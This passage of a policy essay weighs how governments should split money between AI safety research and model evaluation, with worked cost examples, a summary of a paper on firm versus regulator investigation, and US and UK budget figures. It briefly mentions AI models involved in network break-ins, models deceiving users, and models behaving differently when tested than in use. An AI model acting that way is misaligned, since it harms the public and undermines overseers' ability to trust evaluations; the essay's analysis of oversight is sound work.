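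Developers are also tightening the conditions for outside testing. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes new rules for outside testers, which are reasonable after a summer in which tests by outsiders led to break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in both sets of incidents were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards. The new rules keep tests from harming the public, but they also let the company being examined decide what the examiner may do. A government could avoid this by writing the safety rules itself and applying them to developers' own tests too.

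Testers depend on developers for tools and technical access as well as permission. AISI needs developers to switch off their filters, and its most in-depth work on biological safeguards used versions of the model that comply with any request, along with the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor. For the Astra test, it used a version of Petri, a tool first released by Anthropic. Shared tools make results easier to compare, but a government test that uses them may miss the same dangers as the developer's own test.

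Testers also have little time. Apollo Research, a private group that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing window was short. A developer can still truthfully describe such a model as independently tested.

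Governments need people who can find what a leading developer missed, and developers want to hire the same people. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, which recommends that California strengthen its evaluation capacity, offers a small example. Since working on it, one of its 13 authors has moved to Anthropic and one of its five advisers to OpenAI, while another author has joined the California office that receives incident reports. These are policy specialists, not laboratory testers, so their moves are weak evidence of how many staff AISI or CAISI lose. They do suggest a conflict of interest that any small field will have, because examiners may hope for jobs at the companies they examine. Waiting periods before taking such jobs would reduce the conflict but make government posts less attractive.

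Secrecy limits how far outsiders can check government testers' findings. AISI's results rest on access that outside researchers don't have, so the public has to trust AISI much as a regulator without testers has to trust the developer. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full account of a successful attack would help attackers. In the Astra case, OpenAI's summary was the only public version of AISI's findings for 25 days, while customers were already deciding whether to use the model. Publishing the underlying records helps where it is safe to do so. Anthropic has released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 break-in, so anyone who doubts its revised account of what the model was doing can check that account against the evidence. Models may also behave differently when they are tested than when they are in use, which weakens every kind of evaluation.

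## How the information gap changes the split between research and regulation

A government whose testers can't reliably tell dangerous models from safe ones is sometimes right to regulate less and spend the money on safety research instead. But research that makes a safeguard cheaper does little for a regulator that doesn't know which developers need it, unless the safeguard becomes cheap enough to require of everyone.

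Economists call two things complements when having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when having one makes the other less valuable. Safety research and information about models can be either, depending mainly on what a safeguard costs and how much harm it prevents.

### One model in five

In a hypothetical example, one model in five is dangerous and will do harm of 100 unless its developer installs a safeguard costing 30. The regulator can require the safeguard but can't tell which models are dangerous. Requiring it for every model costs 30 per model, while requiring nothing leads to an average harm of 20, so the regulator does best to require nothing. If the regulator could identify the dangerous models, it would require the safeguard only for those, at an average cost of 0.2 × 30 = 6 per model. Perfect information is therefore worth 20 − 6 = 14 per model.

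A realistic test is worth less. Suppose it catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It then flags 24% of all models and misses the 4% that are dangerous but pass, for an average loss of

0.24 × 30 + 0.04 × 100 = 11.2.

The test is worth 8.8.

Now add safety research that makes the safeguard cheaper.

| Cost of the safeguard | Average loss without information | Average loss with perfect information | Value of perfect information |
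|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 22 | 20 | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 15 | 15 | 3 | 12 |

If research cuts the cost of the safeguard to 22, a regulator with perfect information gains 1.6. A regulator without information gains nothing, because requiring every developer to install the safeguard still costs more than the average harm of 20. Research and information are therefore complements at this cost. If research cuts the cost to 15, they become substitutes. The uninformed regulator can now require the safeguard everywhere and gains 5, while the informed regulator gains only 3 because just one developer in five has to install it.

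The sign changes at a cost of 17.5, where both regulators have gained equally from the fall in cost from 30. As the cost falls from 30 to 20, only the informed regulator benefits, gaining 2 in total. Below 20, each further unit of reduction saves the uninformed regulator 1 and the informed regulator 0.2, so the uninformed regulator catches up by 0.8 per unit and closes the gap of 2 after another 2.5 units. With the imperfect test instead of perfect information, the sign changes at about 16.8.

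These comparisons start from a safeguard that costs 30. If it already costs 20 or less, every further saving makes information less valuable.

A government may want to buy both even when they are substitutes. At a cost of 15, the imperfect test reduces the average loss from 15 to 7.6, and with the test in use the cheaper safeguard still saves 3.6. The budget changes only for projects near the margin. Research costing 4 would be worth buying for an uninformed regulator, which gains 5 from it, but not for one that already had the test and would gain only 3.6.

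### Larger harms and weaker safeguards

If a dangerous model would do harm of 1,000 instead of 100, the average harm is 200, so even an uninformed regulator should require the safeguard, which costs 30, for every model. Research and information are then substitutes from the first unit of savings, because any reduction in the safeguard's cost applies to every model if the regulator is uninformed, but to only one in five if it is informed.

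The imperfect test also becomes useless for deciding whom to exempt. A regulator that relied on it would lose 0.24 × 30 + 0.04 × 1,000 = 47.2, so it would do better to keep the universal rule. With the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to catch more than about 89% of dangerous models to be worth using. For catastrophic risks, a government with mediocre tests has good reason to fund cheaper safeguards, or much better tests, before more of the current testing.

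That conclusion depends on the safeguard being effective, and the example assumes it removes all the harm. If a safeguard costing 30 prevented only half of the original harm of 100, perfect information would be worth 4 instead of 14. Research that made this safeguard fully effective at the same cost would be worth 10 to the informed regulator and nothing to the uninformed one. So research that makes safeguards more effective can complement information even where research that makes them cheaper does not.

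The example also assumes that the regulator knows how common dangerous models are, that developers obey the rule and don't move risky work out of sight, and that the regulator cares only about average losses. It leaves out the cost of the information and the research. The most important assumption is that the regulator can impose the safeguard at all. If it can't, the loss stays at 20 no matter how good the test is or how cheap the safeguard is, unless developers act on their own.

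Developers might install a safeguard voluntarily if research made it cheap enough. A developer that knows its model is dangerous, and expects to bear a fifth of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers, will pay up to 20 for a safeguard. It would refuse one costing 22 but install one costing 15. If every such developer installed the cheaper one, the average loss would fall to 3 without the regulator learning anything, so research would have made both the rule and the information unnecessary. This can't happen when developers don't know that their models are dangerous, as OpenAI and Anthropic didn't in several of the incidents of 2026.

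### Measurement research counts on both sides

Research can also improve the test. If better methods raised its detection rate from 80% to 95% and cut its false alarm rate from 10% to 5%, the average loss with the original safeguard would fall by 3.3, from 11.2 to 7.9. Keeping the old test but cutting the cost of the safeguard from 30 to 22 would reduce the average loss by 1.9. Which improvement is the better investment depends on how much each costs to develop.

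Work on better tests is done like other research. Scientists design experiments, most attempts fail, and other people can reuse what succeeds. But it also makes regulation possible, because regulators can't apply a rule for dangerous models without some way to recognise them. A budget that divides all spending into "research" and "regulation" has to put this work in one column, even though it belongs partly in both.

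Research on testing models reduces harm differently from research that makes them safer. A training method that makes a model less likely to attack other people's networks helps wherever developers use it, even if nobody outside the company hears of it. A better test of how likely a model is to do this helps only if somebody acts on the result, by delaying a release, fixing the model or choosing another supplier.

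Some work both makes AI systems safer and produces evidence about them. A monitor that blocks an agent's dangerous actions also produces logs that can serve as evidence. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might reveal that a model is deceiving its users and also help its developer correct it. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress request funding for the US standards agency NIST, lists interpretability, testing, security and evaluation as parts of one programme.

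Safety researchers also need good measurement to tell whether a training method made a model safer. A researcher who had seen OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra but not AISI's might have kept refining a method that failed in the situations AISI tested.

Measurement research suffers from the spillover problem that Jaffe and colleagues describe, and developers have a further reason to underinvest in it because a more sensitive test may delay a launch. An ordinary research subsidy would make up for the spillover but would let a developer choose questions that are unlikely to reveal problems. Governments can avoid this by funding outside researchers and having someone other than the developers set the questions, though the researchers would still need access to the models.

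### Whether firms or regulators should investigate

How much the firm and the regulator should each spend also depends on which of them investigates harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, model a firm with fixed resources, so that whatever it spends on investigating harm lowers its chance of finishing the product. They give the example of OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not provide them, and later disbanded the team. In the model, the regulator can investigate only after the product reaches the market, and must spend more to have a better chance of finding out whether the product is harmful.

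The benchmark is a single planner who chooses for both the firm and the regulator. The planner would always have the regulator investigate if the firm hasn't discovered how harmful the product is, but would have the firm investigate only if the early warning is worth the added risk of losing the product.

A simplified version of their model shows how closely the two decisions are linked. A product is worth 1 to society and is equally likely to cause harm of 0 or 4. The firm's chance of finishing the product equals the share of its resources spent on development, and its chance of discovering the harm equals the share spent on investigation. The regulator's cost rises with the square of its own chance of discovering the harm.

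| What it costs the regulator to be certain | Share of the firm's resources that should go to investigation | Chance of finding out that the regulator should pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 100% |

When public investigation gets cheaper, the firm should investigate less, and in the last row it should leave all of the investigation to the regulator. The two efforts are therefore substitutes in the sense used so far. Figueroa and his co-authors use "substitutes" and "complements" differently, to describe how both efforts change as the product becomes more valuable to society. While that value is below the expected harm, the regulator should do more and the firm less as the value rises, so they call the efforts substitutes. Once the value exceeds the expected harm, both should do less as it rises, so they call the efforts complements. Both efforts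 in their model produce information about harm, so their result doesn't directly apply to research that makes products safer.

In practice, firms decide for themselves whether to investigate, and the paper finds that a firm has no reason to do so before sale if the law leads the regulator to act efficiently afterwards. When the expected harm is no greater than the product's total value, the regulator allows the product if nobody has established its harm, so proof of harm can only bring the firm a fine. When the expected harm is greater, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes that the harm is small enough. But to make the regulator investigate as much as it should, the law has to set fines that take all the firm's profit, so the firm gains nothing by avoiding the ban.

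If the expected harm exceeds the product's value to consumers, the law can still get the firm to investigate the right amount. To do so, the law must give the regulator less money than the regulator could usefully spend, let it ban products without proof of harm, and keep fines below the maximum. If the expected harm is lower than the product's value, no combination of these policies works. For new technologies that regulators find hard to assess, Figueroa and colleagues recommend something close to an approval rule, with lenient treatment for firms that come forward with proof of harm.

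Several conditions behind these results fit AI poorly. In the paper's model, the firm can't withhold information because whatever it discovers becomes public at once. According to the paper, the effect would probably be ambiguous if firms could choose what to disclose. The product can't be modified, whereas a developer can retrain an AI model or add safeguards. The regulator never sees a product before release, although AISI often does. The product also does no harm while the regulator investigates, but a fast-acting AI agent easily could.

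The warning about crowding out still matters for budgets because public evaluation may partly replace testing that developers would otherwise have done. In that case, another £10 million for a government tester adds less than £10 million of testing. METR's investigation of Anthropic had the opposite effect, since preparing for it led the company to find its fourth break-in. But METR can't fine Anthropic or ban its models, so the case doesn't show what would happen under the regulator in the paper.

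### When to wait for evidence

A government also has to decide whether to buy information before it sets rules, which is the choice behind the evidence dilemma. In a two-year version of the first example, a dangerous model does its harm in each year it lacks the safeguard, the safeguard costs the same each year, and a perfect test becomes available after the first year. The regulator can wait for the test, or require the safeguard of everyone at once and then exempt the models the test clears. If the rule proves impossible to repeal, everyone pays for the safeguard in both years.

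| | Loss over two years if the regulator waits | If it acts now and exempts safe models later | If it acts now and can't repeal the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm 100, safeguard 30 | 26 | 36 | 60 |
| Harm 100, safeguard 15 | 23 | 18 | 30 |
| Harm 1,000, safeguard 30 | 206 | 36 | 60 |

In the first row, the regulator should wait, because the safeguard costs more than the average harm it would prevent. In the last row, it should act immediately, even if it can never repeal the rule.

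In the middle row, the better choice depends on whether the regulator can reverse its decision. Waiting costs 5 more than acting if it can, but saves 7 if it can't, because waiting keeps a narrower rule possible. A law that expires after a year unless the legislature renews it would make the better result more likely. Whenever the regulator is free to use the test, it should be willing to pay for it, even where it has already acted, because exempting safe models in the second year saves 12 with the cheaper safeguard and 24 with the more expensive one.

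Other work on regulation contains similar ideas. Figueroa and his co-authors cite Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) on the choice between approving an action in advance and correcting it afterwards, when reversal is costly. They also cite Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) and Gans (2024), and summarise both papers as finding that it is often best for society to adopt a potentially harmful technology gradually. One way to do this is a limited release followed by approval, but this does not help if the first few users could cause the catastrophe.

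Waiting is also worthwhile only if the evidence is likely enough to arrive. In the middle row, with a rule that can't be repealed, the regulator should wait if the test has a better than 42% chance of being ready after a year, and otherwise accept the universal rule. If the test arrives but is only as good as the imperfect one above, waiting leads to a loss of 27.6, still slightly better than 30.

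Evidence about AI can also go out of date while a government waits for it, as AISI's prediction about its Zero Energy network did. A year spent studying current models may therefore reveal little about the models a new rule would cover. Testing methods stay useful longer than results, because testers can apply a good method to the next model. This is a reason to start measurement research early, and a reason not to postpone a rule just to get one more round of scores.

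### What governments spend

Governments have budgeted money for some of this work. The US Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal appropriations, quotes an instruction to spend "no less than $55,000,000" of it on AI research and measurement science, including up to $10 million for CAISI.

CAISI's $10 million is unchanged from the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. The next budget was still unsettled in November, when the government was operating on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026).

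The British government has announced much larger sums. It has promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), or about $161 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same month's Budget added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

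AISI's Alignment Project is the main British grant programme for safety research with a published total. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) put its funding at more than £27 million in February, supporting 60 projects in eight countries, with a second round of grants expected later in the year. Some of this money is private. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million, and Microsoft is also a funder. In March 2025, the UK government also launched a £5 million fund for outside research on AI security, covering the misuse of AI and the failure of critical systems.

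| Funding | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | Testing and standards |
| Other AI work at NIST, fiscal 2026 | About $45 million | Research and measurement science |
| AISI, announced October 2026 | £120 million extra | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents |
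| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, partly private | Safety research grants |
| AISI Challenge Fund, from March 2025 | £5 million | Outside research on AI security |

The £120 million in the table pays for research as well as evaluation, so comparing it with the £27 million for safety research doesn't show that Britain favours evaluation by more than four to one. If half of the £120 million went to work that makes models safer, safety research would get more in total, with £87 million against £60 million for testing and standards. The two sums may also cover different periods. Spread over four years, £120 million would be £30 million a year.

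Even if these sums were perfectly divided into categories, they wouldn't show whether the mix is right. In the worked example, the right mix depended on the cost of a safeguard, the size of the harm and the quality of the test, none of which appears in a budget. A government needs to know what the next £1 million would achieve in each use, and it can't work that out from total past spending.

The figures also exclude what developers spend on their own safety research and testing. Figueroa and his co-authors cite a 2024 study in which nearly 90% of AI firms with commercial patents did no research on responsible AI. That suggests a general shortage of such research, but most of those firms don't train frontier models, so the study is weak evidence about the few companies that do.

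The British package also includes spending that falls outside the split between research and regulation. HM Treasury announced £65 million to strengthen the monitoring of biological threats and develop medical countermeasures, which can reduce the damage from an attack whichever model the attacker used. If this spending cut the harm in the first example from 100 to 60, the uninformed regulator's loss would fall from 20 to 12, while the informed regulator's would stay at 6. Perfect information would then be worth 6 instead of 14, so this kind of preparation partly substitutes for knowing which models are dangerous.

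Comparing the two governments' testers is more informative, because they examine many of the same models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's annual budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. With a gap that large, at least one government is probably spending the wrong amount, but the comparison can't show which. The United States can learn from British results without paying for them, so its low spending might reflect free-riding as well as neglect. Hiring is another obstacle, though it is connected to money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that skilled testers could easily earn more in the private sector.

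The value of a testing budget also depends on who learns the results. The Associated Press reports that the American centre, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Officials in Washington may still use its findings, but a state regulator, a hospital or another developer can't act on results it never sees. Doubling the centre's budget to $20 million wouldn't change that unless the centre started publishing again.
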